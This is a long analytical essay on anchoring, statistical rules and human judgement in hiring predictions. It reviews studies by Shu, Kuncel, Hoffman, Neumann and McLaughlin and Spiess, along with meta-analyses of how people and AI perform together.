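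People with more hiring experience stayed slightly further from the anchor, with a correlation of 0.12 between experience and average deviation. They were also slightly less accurate (a correlation of −0.08), so departing from the anchor didn't help them. Shu suggests they may have relied on rules from past hiring that didn't suit this task. But participants' experience averaged 1.92 out of 5, so we can learn little from this sample about full-time recruiters.

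Cognitive ability had no overall relation to average deviation from the anchor (0.02), but people with higher scores were more consistent (0.30) and more accurate (0.14). They seem to have made better adjustments of about the same size. Higher ability went with larger deviations only among people who thought the anchor came from a formula, which Shu found counterintuitive and couldn't explain. None of the five decision-making styles Shu measured, such as a preference for intuition or for careful analysis, predicted how close people stayed to the anchor.

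These weak results don't show that everyone is equally easy to anchor. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues use more than 50,000 anchored estimates to question whether researchers can measure individual susceptibility. An unreliable measure will correlate weakly even with traits that are related to susceptibility. Averaging over 40 predictions should make Shu's measure more reliable than one based on a few estimates, but Shu doesn't report its reliability.

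### People who beat the anchor

Among people who saw the anchor, how far they departed from it was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of −0.02). Shu then split these 1,045 participants into the 669 whose predictions were more accurate than the anchor and the 376 whose predictions were less accurate. In the more accurate group, people who departed further from the anchor tended to outperform it by more (0.38). In the less accurate group, people who departed further tended to underperform it by more (−0.43). The correlations between departure and accuracy itself ran in the same directions but were much smaller, at 0.10 and −0.17.

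According to Shu, some people had found better weights than equal ones and were right to depart from the anchor, while the rest would have done better to stay close to it. This is plausible because participants knew which traits predicted best, which the anchor ignored, and on average their predictions were more accurate than the anchor.

But the same pattern would appear if nobody had any skill. Someone who copies the anchor matches its accuracy, and the further someone departs from it, the more their accuracy can differ from the anchor's in either direction. If every participant had departed at random, some would still have beaten the anchor by luck, and the largest leads would mostly belong to people who had departed far from it. Dividing participants by whether they beat the anchor would then give a positive correlation in one group and a negative one in the other.

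Luck could account for more than half of the variance in people's leads over the anchor, since each person predicted only 40 outcomes. The leads had a standard deviation of about 0.09. A rough calculation, using the average accuracies and the correlation of 0.87 between people's predictions and the anchor, suggests that chance in which 40 employees each person judged would alone produce a standard deviation of about 0.07.

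A manager can't use this split to decide whether to depart from a score, because she doesn't know beforehand whether she will beat it. Her employer would need some way to predict that. One test would be whether people who beat the anchor on their first 20 predictions also beat it on the next 20. The traits that Shu measured would be of limited help, since even cognitive ability, the trait most strongly related to people's lead over the anchor, had a correlation of only 0.20 with it.

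People can beat an anchor only if they don't accept it completely. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023), a theoretical paper, models a person who chooses from a shortlist drawn up by an algorithm. If the person takes the algorithm's ranking as the truth, and so departs from it only by mistake, the two together are always less accurate than the algorithm alone, however accurate each would be separately. Shu's participants gave ratings instead of choosing from a ranking, but the same reasoning applies, because someone who fully believes a number can only copy it or add errors to it. An employer who uses anchoring deliberately therefore wants a pull strong enough to steady people's judgement but weak enough that they still use what they know.

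### How firm the accuracy gain is

Shu chose a simple anchor so that participants could improve on it and would have a reason to try for the bonus. The result therefore applies to an aid that is about as accurate as the people using it. Departing from an anchor based on the best weights would do harm more often, and Shu recommends testing such an anchor. If the anchor were much worse than people's own judgement, moving towards it would probably make their predictions less accurate. Shu tested only one quality of anchor, so the experiment can't show how accurate an anchor must be to help rather than harm.

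The experiment also had no group that saw an arbitrary number, so it can't show how much of the effect came from anchoring and how much from reasonable trust in a prediction that the instructions had called accurate. Shu describes the whole effect as anchoring.

The difference in accuracy has a p-value of 0.02, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 0.06. Kuncel, who supervised the dissertation, also wrote a conference poster with Shu that has the same title and date, May 2018. Its abstract reports that the anchor improved "the consistency but not accuracy" of people's judgements. Conference abstracts are often due months in advance, so this one may describe a smaller sample or an earlier analysis. Still, a small gain that appears in only one of the two accounts is weak support for the claim that anchoring improves hiring predictions.

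Shu's method of removing careless participants is a larger problem. The main check compared each person's answers in the fourth and fifth steps of a trial. Someone who called the anchor too high should then have given a lower number, and someone who called it too low, a higher one. Someone who called it appropriate should have stayed within five points. Shu excluded 144 people whose answers were consistent on fewer than 81% of trials.

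The control group never answered the fourth question, so the check couldn't apply to them. Unless Shu used an equivalent check that the dissertation doesn't describe, all 144 people excluded came from the groups that saw an anchor, and equally careless people stayed in the control group. The control group ended with 189 people and the other six groups averaged 174, which is consistent with this, though chance could easily produce that gap.

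If Shu assigned people evenly, about 1,200 of them saw an anchor, and the check removed 12% of these. Suppose 12% of the control group were careless too, and the anchor had no effect on anyone else. We can then calculate how badly the careless people would have to perform for them alone to account for each difference.

| Measure | Saw the anchor | Control group | Average needed among careless people |
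|---|---|---|---|
| Average deviation | 10.14 | 17.49 | 71 |
| Correlation with the anchor | 0.87 | 0.68 | −0.71 |
| Consistency | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Careless answers can't explain the anchor's pull, because random answers wouldn't miss the anchor by an average of 71 points or have a strong negative correlation with it. But careless answers could easily explain the gains in accuracy and consistency. Random answers would have an accuracy of about zero, and their consistency would be around 0.36, because a regression with five predictors will fit any 40 numbers to some degree.

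The control group's accuracy also varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.20 compared with 0.14. A minority of careless participants could explain the wider spread, but so could an anchor that kept poor judges' predictions from straying too far. Putting the 144 excluded people back into the analysis would make the groups comparable again and show how much of the gain remains.

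## The case for letting a fixed rule decide

Shu tried to move people towards a simple score while leaving them free to correct it. Many psychologists who study prediction would question whether an employer should let anyone correct a good score. Paul Meehl started this debate in 1954 with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. From the many comparisons since then, Marvin Neumann and colleagues conclude that rules often predict as well as people or better, especially when the outcome is human performance. Neumann and his fellow Groningen psychologists Susan Niessen and Rob Meijer have made the case for rules in hiring, as have Scott Highhouse and Nathan Kuncel. People who accept this case welcome the pull towards a good formula and think the problem is that people move only part of the way to its prediction.

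Employers often answer that they use both a fixed rule and their own judgment. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment*, quote Grove and Meehl's reply to this. In their example, an equation predicts that Jones will do well at dental school, and the dean's committee, looking at the same facts, predicts that Jones will do poorly. The school must admit or reject Jones, so it would be absurd to answer, "The methods don't compete, we use both of them." The committee could look at the equation's prediction before deciding, which is Sawyer's clinical synthesis. But the members would still make the final prediction in their heads, so Neumann and colleagues count this as holistic prediction.

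### When a departure costs accuracy

A formula can be more accurate than a manager without making her prediction worthless. Two predictions with different errors can be more accurate together than either is alone. If we standardise both, adding a little of the manager's prediction to the formula's improves accuracy only when

$$r_m > r_f \times r_{mf}$$

- $r_m$ is the validity of the manager's predictions.
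- $r_f$ is the validity of the formula's predictions.
- $r_{mf}$ is the correlation between the manager's predictions and the formula's.

In the lens model, this condition fails when the formula has the best possible weights and the manager knows nothing relevant beyond the scores. With the best weights, the formula's validity equals $R_e$, the predictability of performance from the scores, and the manager's predictions correlate with the formula's at $G \times R_s$, her matching times her consistency. Because she knows nothing relevant beyond the scores, $C$ is zero and her own validity is $G \times R_e \times R_s$. The two sides of the inequality are then equal, so the best weight for her prediction is zero, and every departure from the formula lowers accuracy on average.

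No employer meets both conditions exactly. A company estimates its weights from limited data, and a manager sometimes knows something that no score records, which is the main argument for leaving the decision to her. But the result hardly changes if $C$ is small. One example compares a formula that has the best weights and a validity of 0.44 with a manager who has the average values Karelaia and Hogarth found: matching of 0.81, consistency of 0.80 and $C$ of 0.05.

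| How the employer gets the prediction | Validity |
|---|---|
| Manager alone | 0.31 |
| Manager moves 40% of the way to the formula | 0.40 |
| Formula alone | 0.44 |
| Best possible mix, with about 10% weight on the manager | 0.44 |

The best mix of a manager's prediction and the formula's beats the formula alone by only about 0.001. A manager who starts at 50, sees the formula's 70 and settles on 58 has moved 40% of the way to the formula. If she does this for every applicant, her predictions become much more accurate but remain less accurate than the formula's.

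### How much validity people lose

In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) collected 25 samples from 17 studies in which a rule and an expert predicted the same outcome from the same information. The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and in many cases they had more information about the applicants than the rule used.

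Many of the rules were regressions, whose weights fit the people whose data produced them better than they fit anyone else. Kuncel and colleagues therefore estimated each rule's validity in two ways. The lower estimate applies when an employer derives weights from one group and uses them on the next. The higher estimate assumes the employer keeps refining the weights with more data.

| Criterion | Samples | Experts | Rule, new applicants | Rule, refined weights |
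|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Advancement | 5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Training performance | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grade point average | 6 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Kuncel and colleagues say that rules improve predictions of job performance by more than 50%, because a validity of 0.44 is 57% higher than one of 0.28. With the lower estimate, the improvement is 43%. An employer choosing the better of two people drawn at random would be right about 59 times in 100 with a validity of 0.28, and about 64 or 65 times with a validity of 0.44. Both validities are probably underestimates, because the studies didn't provide enough data to correct for unreliable performance ratings or for employers having already screened out weaker applicants.

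The evidence is weaker for the other work outcomes. Only two small samples cover training, and the rules' advantage for advancement disappears with the lower estimate. Assessors can also influence advancement, if a company promotes people partly because assessors rated them highly.

Fixed rules predicted better than assessors even when the rules were not fitted to data. The meta-analysis lists eight comparisons with such rules, which give every factor the same weight, and the rule predicted better in every one. All eight come from workplaces. Five concern job performance, where the simple averages are 0.33 for the rules and 0.23 for the assessors. The advantage is smaller here, about 0.09 instead of 0.16, so fitted regressions may account for part of it. The most lopsided result, 0.78 for the rule and 0.35 for the assessors, comes from a regression fitted to 35 people.

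Some of the comparisons are weaker than they look. For one of the nine job performance samples, the two figures compared come from different meta-analyses, and Kuncel and colleagues acknowledge that the assessors may not have had the same information the rule used. In one academic sample of 38 students, faculty ratings predicted better than the rule, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.54. The rule had the higher correlation in the other 24 comparisons, before any adjustment for fitting.

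*A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015) covers 39 studies in which one or more assessors used judgement to combine the results of several methods, and concludes that their recommendations were useful predictors. This is consistent with Kuncel and colleagues, whose experts also had a positive validity for every criterion. An employer would lose something by dropping its assessors without replacing them, but it could do better than it does now by keeping their ratings and letting a rule combine them.

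### Why people lose with the same information

Karelaia and Hogarth's averages imply that a typical person would reach 0.81 × 0.80 = 65% of the best formula's accuracy, ignoring the small contribution from $C$. In the studies of job performance, the experts' 0.28 is 64% of the rules' 0.44. The two figures come from different tasks, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but the lens model can explain why hiring managers do worse than rules without assuming that the managers are unusual.

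An inconsistent manager may treat one applicant's career history as decisive and barely glance at the next one's. Research summarised by Kuncel and colleagues suggests that such shifts are usually mistakes. In 1970 Goldberg showed that a formula built from a judge's own past predictions can predict better than the judge. The formula copies the judge's average weights, good or bad, and leaves out the variation.

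The manager in the earlier lens model example had an accuracy of 0.36. If a computer applied her own weights to every applicant without variation, its accuracy would be predictability times matching, or 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45. To reach 0.45 herself, she would need knowledge beyond the scores that gave her a $C$ of about 0.17, more than three times the average that Karelaia and Hogarth found.

Low matching means that the manager's average weights are wrong. One common suspicion is that she gives too much weight to vivid interview cues, such as a candidate's face, voice or awkward silences, compared with a score on a cognitive ability test. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that assessors may respond to aspects of a candidate's personality or manner that have nothing to do with later performance. They leave this for future research to test, and their data can't distinguish this effect from inconsistency.

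They also argue that a predictor that adds no information can still improve a person's predictions if it leaves her less attention for worthless cues. This bears on the pull of decision aids, because a formula's output is such a predictor. Anyone could calculate it from scores already in the file, but on a manager's screen it competes for her attention with such cues as a candidate's awkward silence.

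Kuncel and colleagues argue that a formula can stay useful when a job changes, though employers sometimes object that it goes out of date while an experienced manager adapts. They reply that the main dimensions of jobs have stayed stable over decades, and that a weighted sum keeps most of its validity when the ideal weights change, unless a predictor that used to help starts to hurt. If a job did change that much, an expert could choose new weights, and a formula that used them should still do better than the expert's case-by-case predictions. Similarly, a company with too few employees to estimate its own weights can take them from published research or average the opinions of several experts.

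### Experts who had the statistical prediction

Experts who can see a rule's prediction should do better than those who can't, but they may still do worse than the rule. Kuncel's 1999 master's thesis compared assessors with a unit-weighted rule, using workplace data on 270 people. The 2013 meta-analysis lists the assessors' method as "clinical synthesis". Their predictions had a validity of 0.20 for job performance and 0.23 for advancement, compared with 0.31 and 0.37 for the rule. If the label has Sawyer's meaning, the assessors saw a statistical prediction, and their validity was still more than a third lower than the rule's. The list doesn't describe what they saw, though, and has no figures for assessors who worked without a prediction, so we can't tell how much they gained from having one.

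### Recruiters who overruled a hiring test

Recruiters meet applicants, know the workplace and may have good reasons to disagree with a score. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied what happened when recruiters at 15 companies could overrule a hiring test. The companies were all hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. The companies encouraged recruiters to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred, so the rating was a reference.

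The main criterion was how long people stayed, which matters in these jobs because the median worker left after 99 days and the first several weeks were paid training. The companies introduced the test at different times in different locations, so the economists could compare hires made with and without it. After adjusting for differences between locations, hiring months and other conditions, they found that people hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer, or about 14% longer when they counted only jobs that had already ended. The rating seems to have improved hiring even when used only as a reference.

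Hoffman and colleagues then examined how often recruiters hired against the rating. For each hire, they counted one exception for every better-rated applicant in the same pool who went unhired, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible in that pool. Suppose a pool has four green applicants, three yellow and one red, and the recruiter has two jobs to fill. If she hires one green applicant and one yellow, three green applicants go unhired, so she has made three exceptions. The most she could have made was ten, by hiring the red applicant and a yellow one, so her exception rate is 30%. The average rate across the companies' pools was 22%.

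Recruiters who overruled the test more often made worse hires, the opposite of what we would expect if they overruled it only when they knew better. People hired by a recruiter whose exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) above average stayed in the job about 6% less time than those hired by an average recruiter at the same location with similar applicants. The test also helped less where recruiters overruled it more. It increased the time hires stayed by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a location one standard deviation above average.

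The study did not randomly assign recruiters to follow or overrule the test, so other differences between them could explain the result. The data also include hires but not job offers. A recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned her down would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues found the same result in pools that had at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely but still possible.

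Another check comes closer to testing individual exceptions, and it suggests that recruiters' first choices were no better than the test's, and possibly worse. It looks at applicants whom a recruiter passed over but who got a job at the same company a month or more later. Green applicants in this group stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, although this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. Compared with red applicants hired ahead of them, green applicants stayed about 14% longer and yellow applicants about 12% longer.

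Hoffman and colleagues also had output per hour for about a quarter of hires (in a call centre, this would be the number of calls a person handles). Recruiters who made more exceptions didn't hire noticeably more productive people, which suggests they weren't passing over workers who would stay longer to get more productive ones.

This is good evidence that recruiters hiring for simple, repetitive jobs overrule a useful test too often, but not that they should never overrule it. The study compares recruiters who make many exceptions with recruiters who make few, and some of those few exceptions may be justified. A company could keep the justified ones by limiting each recruiter to a small number of exceptions, and Hoffman and colleagues cite theoretical work by Frankel on when such a limit is best. They also warn that their result may not carry over to skilled jobs with complex tasks. These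 recruiters generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had less chance than most managers to learn from their mistakes.

### Why so few employers use a rule

In a 1987 survey by Ryan and Sackett, only 2.5% of 163 psychologists who assessed individuals for employers combined their information purely by rule. Another 41.8% used clinical synthesis, in which they consulted a statistical prediction but made the final judgment themselves, and 55.7% worked holistically, without such a prediction.

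More recently, Neumann and colleagues ran surveys of 323 people who made decisions in psychological and human resources practice, and held two focus groups. Many survey respondents said they mostly combined information holistically, usually in teams. Their most common reasons for not using a rule were that they didn't have one and that other people in the organisation wouldn't accept it. Some didn't turn interviews and other impressions into the numbers a rule requires. Others didn't believe the research supporting rules, or thought that combining judgement with a rule produced the best decisions. One of the surveys recruited most of its 93 participants through a German network for people interested in evidence-based hiring, so ordinary employers may use rules even less.

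These answers suggest that not all avoidance of rules comes from dislike. A manager may not follow a formula because she doesn't have one, which her employer could fix with a spreadsheet. The worry about what others will think is harder to fix. In *The Effects of Autonomy in Mechanical Prediction on Perceived Stakeholder Perceptions*, Neumann, Niessen and colleagues cite research by Nolan and others that found managers expect to lose professional status if they follow standardised hiring practices, and call this the "threat of technological unemployment".

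One response is to explain the evidence to managers. In *Education Increases Decision-Rule Use* (2021), Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues showed a short video about why rules predict better than people to some of their 171 participants, who were mostly students. Those who saw it stayed closer to a decision rule in a task with real performance data. Their predictions were also more accurate immediately afterwards, but this gain was gone by a second session a month later.

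In the same experiment, some participants could earn money for accurate predictions. In earlier research, such payments had led people to depart more from a rule and predict worse, perhaps because they tried harder and changed strategy more often. In this experiment, the payments slightly increased use of the rule. So a company that holds managers responsible for the quality of their hires can't assume that this alone will make them follow a good formula more or less closely.

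### Procedures that leave people a say

Employers could also give managers some control over the rule. Kuncel and colleagues don't expect rules to replace judgement in the foreseeable future, and they suggest compromises. An employer could use a rule to screen out most applicants and have people choose among the final few, or require managers to explain in writing any departure from its score. They also suggest that experts use the score "as an anchor and make limited (or consensus based) adjustments", which treats the score's pull on judgement as useful, as Shu later did.

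The applicant from the first example shows how the main compromises differ. Her scores were 80 for cognitive ability, 70 for conscientiousness and 45 for the interview. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the formula gave 70, while the manager's own prediction was 50. The choices in this table are made up.

| Procedure | What the manager does | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic prediction | Combines the scores in her head | 50 |
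| Weights for each applicant | Gives this applicant's scores weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 | 57 |
| One set of weights | Chooses weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 for all applicants | 64 |
| Free adjustment | Sees 70 and lowers it to 58 | 58 |
| Limited adjustment | Sees 70 and lowers it by the permitted 5 points | 65 |
| Own rating as a predictor | Enters her 50, which counts for 20% beside the formula's 70 | 66 |
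| Fixed rule | Accepts the formula's prediction | 70 |

Setting new weights for each applicant leaves nearly all the inconsistency in place, even though the method looks mechanical. By changing the weights, the manager can get any number from 45 to 80 for this applicant. If she already feels that the right answer is 50, she can get it by giving the interview a weight of about 0.86 and cognitive ability the rest.

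If she has to choose one set of weights for everyone, two applicants with the same scores will get the same prediction, though she may still choose bad weights. With the earlier values, this consistency would raise her accuracy from 0.36 to 0.45.

Letting an evaluator freely adjust a rule's score is clinical synthesis, so its accuracy depends on the size and direction of her adjustments. Limiting them to five points caps the damage from a bad adjustment, but also the benefit on the rare occasion when she knows something decisive.

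An evaluator can enter her own rating into the formula as a predictor, which Sawyer called mechanical synthesis. Her rating then has the same weight for every applicant. If that weight is 0.2, for example, misjudging an applicant by 20 points changes the result by only 4. The employer can also check later whether her ratings improve the formula's predictions. If they don't, their best weight is zero, and she may end up with no say in the result.

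Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022) tested most of these procedures in *The Autonomy-validity Dilemma in Mechanical Prediction Procedures*. They ran two experiments with 342 participants in total and published their plans for both in advance. The experiments concern university admission, not hiring. The participants were students who predicted real applicants' first-year grades and chance of dropping out.

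*The Autonomy-Validity Dilemma in Mechanical Judgment Procedures* (2021), an earlier conference poster on the experiments, reports that participants saw each applicant's school grades, admission test score and personal statement. In the first experiment, each of the 150 participants made predictions for five applicants in four ways: holistically, by weighting the predictors separately for each applicant, by choosing one set of weights for all applicants, and by freely adjusting the predictions of an optimal statistical model. They also imagined a procedure in which they couldn't change the model's predictions. The second experiment, with 192 participants and ten applicants, dropped the separate weights for each applicant, which hadn't looked promising, and limited how far participants could adjust the model's predictions.

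Participants felt much less autonomy when they couldn't change the model's predictions than under any other procedure. They also had less intention to use the unchangeable model. Letting them choose one set of weights instead raised that intention by 0.54 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.81 in the second. Participants preferred choosing the weights or adjusting the model.

The gains in validity were much smaller. According to the published abstract, predictions with one set of weights or an adjustable model were in general slightly more valid than holistic ones. The poster reports similar validity across the procedures and gives no firm conclusion about the compromise. In both experiments, the model's own predictions were more valid than participants' predictions under every procedure.

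Telling participants how well each predictor worked helped slightly when they chose weights, but not when they predicted holistically or adjusted the model. This fits the account of why people do worse than a fixed rule. Someone who learns that test scores predict grades well can give the test a larger weight. If she predicts holistically, she has to remember to apply that weight to each new applicant, even while reading a moving personal statement.

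These results warrant caution because the participants were students judging a handful of applicants. They had no professional status to protect, and professionals may care more about having a say. Intention to use a procedure is also weak evidence of what people would do. Thiele and colleagues found that participants' trust in a formula was unrelated to their use of it. Participants also only imagined the unchangeable model, so the results don't show how they would react to using one.

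Better-known support for adjustable rules comes from *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), which found that people were more likely to choose an algorithm if they could adjust its predictions, even within limits, than if they had to accept them unchanged. Neumann and colleagues report that the people who could adjust it also predicted better than people working holistically. But the experiments don't show that the adjustments helped. Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that people often depart from a rule, can't tell which cases call for it, and lose accuracy as a result. Both points can be true, because an adjustable rule can be less accurate than a fixed one but more accurate than no rule.

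A follow-up study by the Groningen researchers, *"Adding an egg" in algorithmic decision making* (2023), extends this approach to what stakeholders think of the procedure. According to its subtitle, greater autonomy improves both people's perceptions and predictive validity. Neumann, Niessen and Meijer again conclude in a later Dutch overview, *Naar een professionelere selectiepsychologie*, that people are more willing to use an algorithm when they keep some autonomy.

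Whether an employer should accept a less accurate procedure depends on how many more managers would use it. Suppose holistic predictions have a validity of 0.28, a fixed rule 0.44 and a compromise 0.32. If one manager in five used the fixed rule and the rest kept making holistic predictions, validity would average 0.31 across managers. The compromise would reach the same average only if four managers in five used it. A compromise that is only slightly better than unaided judgement therefore has to be used by far more managers than the rule to be worth choosing.

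An employer who can make the rule's output a verdict doesn't face this trade-off, because managers can't ignore the output. Hoffman and colleagues warn that taking away managers' discretion could demoralise them. Their study can't show how much, because nobody in it had to follow the test.

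## The case for treating the output as one input to human judgement

People who would leave the decision to the manager argue that she may know something decisive that the formula leaves out, whereas the case for a fixed rule assumes that she knows little of importance beyond the scores. They also argue that somebody has to answer to the applicant for the decision.

### Meehl's broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. An equation gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would still rely on the equation. Psychologists use "broken leg" for any rare, decisive fact that a formula leaves out.

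Adding broken legs to the equation as another predictor wouldn't work well, because researchers estimate weights from past cases and almost none would involve a professor with a broken leg. A person can make the prediction without such cases because she understands how people get to the cinema.

Hiring managers sometimes have knowledge of this kind. A manager may know that an applicant for a driving job lost her licence last week, or that a fire alarm interrupted her ability test. The manager may also know that the job is about to change, which could make weights based on past employees wrong for every applicant.

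The manager's reason for disagreeing with the aid therefore matters more than the size of the disagreement. In the first example, the formula predicted 70 for an applicant and she predicted 50. If she went lower because of the poor interview, she was counting it twice, since the formula had already included it. But perhaps she went lower because the company had just decided the job would be mainly phone sales, and the applicant had mentioned dreading phone calls. Neither fact is in the scores, so 50 could easily be the better prediction.

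Such facts could improve on a formula's predictions. Suppose the formula has a validity of 0.44, and one applicant in 100 has a hidden problem that lowers performance by two standard deviations. A manager who spotted every one of these people and left the formula's other predictions unchanged would raise validity to about 0.48. She would have to make no mistakes, but the gain of about 0.04 is much larger than the 0.001 she could add with the average amount of extra knowledge that Karelaia and Hogarth found.

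The average value of $C$ may also understate what managers know. In a laboratory task where people see only the listed predictors, $C$ can hardly rise above zero, so an average that includes such tasks is a poor guide to a workplace. This objection applies less to Kuncel and colleagues' evidence, because many of their experts had extra information and still predicted job performance less accurately than the rules did.

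### A hiring game with divided information

In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested what happens when a person and an algorithm have different information about the same applicants. They recruited 1,083 people through the website Prolific and asked each to make 25 hiring decisions about hypothetical applicants, who were either good or bad. Participants earned $2.04, plus a $2 bonus if their decision about one randomly chosen applicant was correct. They didn't learn during the task whether their decisions were right.

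An applicant's quality depended on the role they had applied for and on their personality type, labelled A to E. Participants saw the role but not the type, while the algorithms used the type but not the role. Everyone could look at a chart of the whole pool while deciding. The figures in the paper imply that the pool looked like this:

| Personality type | Engineering | Sales | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|
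| A | 2 of 2 good | 0 of 2 good | 0 of 1 good |
| B | 2 of 2 good | 2 of 2 good | 0 of 1 good |
| C | 2 of 2 good | 2 of 2 good | 0 of 1 good |
| D | 2 of 2 good | 2 of 2 good | 1 of 1 good |
| E | 2 of 2 good | 0 of 2 good | 1 of 1 good |

All ten engineers are good, so a participant who sees "Engineering" needs no help. Six of the ten sales applicants are good, as are two of the five in communications. The best strategy using only the role is to hire every engineer and salesperson and reject everyone in communications, which gives 19 correct decisions out of 25, or 76%. An algorithm that uses only the personality type can also get 76% right, but it makes different mistakes.

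The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group with no recommendations or to one of four algorithms. The Predictive algorithm recommended the best decision based on personality type alone, as an employer would want if the output were a verdict. The Complementary algorithm left engineers out of the calculation, because participants were expected to hire them anyway, and recommended the best decision for the other applicants of each type.

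The Triage algorithm made recommendations only for types where participants were likely to need them, so it gave none for types B and C, where someone who uses the role well makes no mistakes. Complementary Triage combined this selectivity with the Complementary algorithm's focus on sales and communications.

| Group | Recommendations | Participants' accuracy | Following every recommendation | Best use of role and recommendation |
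|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 69.5% | | 76% |
| Predictive | Reject A; hire B, C, D, E | 76.2% | 76% | 84% |
| Complementary | Reject A, E; hire B, C, D | 81.6% | 72% | 92% |
| Triage | Reject A; hire D, E | 78.8% | 75% | 92% |
| Complementary Triage | Reject A, E; hire D | 80.1% | 71% | 96% |

(The last two columns follow from the pool above. Where an algorithm gave no recommendation, the figure for following every recommendation assumes that people did as well as the control group.)

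With three of the four algorithms, participants did significantly better than both the control group and the best possible algorithm working alone. With the fourth, the Predictive algorithm, participants only matched the algorithm's own performance, which was the best of the four when deciding alone.

The Complementary algorithm would work poorly as a verdict, because an employer who followed it exactly would reject four good engineers. But it was the most useful aid as a reference, though its lead over Complementary Triage was not statistically significant. An employer therefore needs to decide how managers will use an aid before anyone builds it. An employer who tests only how accurate each aid is on its own could choose the wrong one.

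To design a good reference, an employer needs to know where people go wrong without it. McLaughlin and Spiess propose starting from unaided decisions and recommending the opposite wherever people are wrong more often than right, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. All type D applicants were good, but the control group rejected about a third of them, so a recommendation to hire them could only help. This approach is difficult for a real employer because it doesn't find out how the people it rejected would have performed.

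The game's conditions favoured human judgement. Participants' extra information was certain for 40% of applicants, whereas broken-leg cases are rare. The screen also reminded them that they knew the role but the algorithm had no information about it; in practice, a manager often can't tell what has gone into a score. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received recommendations got at least one question about their own algorithm wrong, and the benefits were clearer among those who answered every question correctly.

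A real company could also enter the role into its software. In this pool, a fixed rule that used both role and personality type would make no mistakes. The experiment supports leaving the decision to a person when she has information that her employer can't turn into a predictor, but employers can turn much of what managers know about a role into predictors.

### Seeing broken legs too often

People who accept Meehl's example may still object that managers will find such exceptions too often. The hiring game gives a rough idea of how often people are wrong to depart from a recommendation. Participants departed from the Predictive algorithm in 19.7% of decisions. They could only hire or reject, so a departure was right exactly when the recommendation was wrong. Departures raised accuracy by only 0.2 points overall, so about half of them must have been wrong.

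People with the Complementary algorithm departed from it more often, in 25.6% of decisions, and about two-thirds of those departures were right. They mostly recognised that they should hire engineers whatever the algorithm recommended. But the average participant in each group made at least two wrong departures in 25 decisions.

Some of this was noise. McLaughlin and Spiess found that, for each role, people without recommendations hired a share of applicants roughly equal to the share who were good. If 60% of sales applicants are good, hiring 60% of them at random gives the right decision 52% of the time, while hiring all of them gives the right decision 60% of the time.

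Real broken legs, meaning decisive facts that the formula misses, are much rarer than engineers were in this game, so false alarms are a bigger problem. If ten of 1,000 applicants have such a fact, a perceptive manager might spot eight of them but also think she sees a broken leg in 5% of the others, about 50 people. Only eight of her 58 departures from the formula would then be justified, about one in seven. In the other 50 cases, she would have replaced the formula's prediction with her own, which is usually less accurate.

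The recruiters Hoffman and colleagues studied made 22% of the exceptions open to them. Rare, decisive facts can hardly explain a rate that high, even allowing for applicants who turned down offers.

Employers could require more than a feeling to justify departing from the equation. Meehl's broken-leg example works because anyone can check whether the leg is broken, the equation doesn't include it, and its effect on the evening's plans is obvious. A lost driving licence meets all three conditions, but "she seemed unenthusiastic" meets none of them if the interviewer has already scored enthusiasm. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that managers explain their departures in writing, which would let an employer apply this test and later check how the exceptions turned out.

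### People with AI against the better of the two

Most experiments outside hiring don't find the benefit that McLaughlin and Spiess found. Their paper cites a 2021 review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles that compared people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm. People with the algorithm did best in only 16 of the articles.

Two larger meta-analyses report the difference between people with AI and each alternative in standard deviations (Hedges' g). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI and includes almost none of the same studies.

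| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Giving people AI improved their work on average, but they still did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The second comparison uses 171 results and has a 95% confidence interval of −0.52 to −0.18.

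*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 analysis, combining people and AI produced a gain of 0.46 over the better of the two when people were stronger, and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Fixed rules usually predict better than managers in hiring, so the loss is the more relevant figure for any decent aid.

These averages are a limited guide to hiring. The 2026 analysis left out rule-based decision aids and simple predictive models, the kinds of aid most of the hiring experiments used. Results also varied widely, and over 90% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. An average over such different tasks can't show what happens when the person has information the AI lacks.

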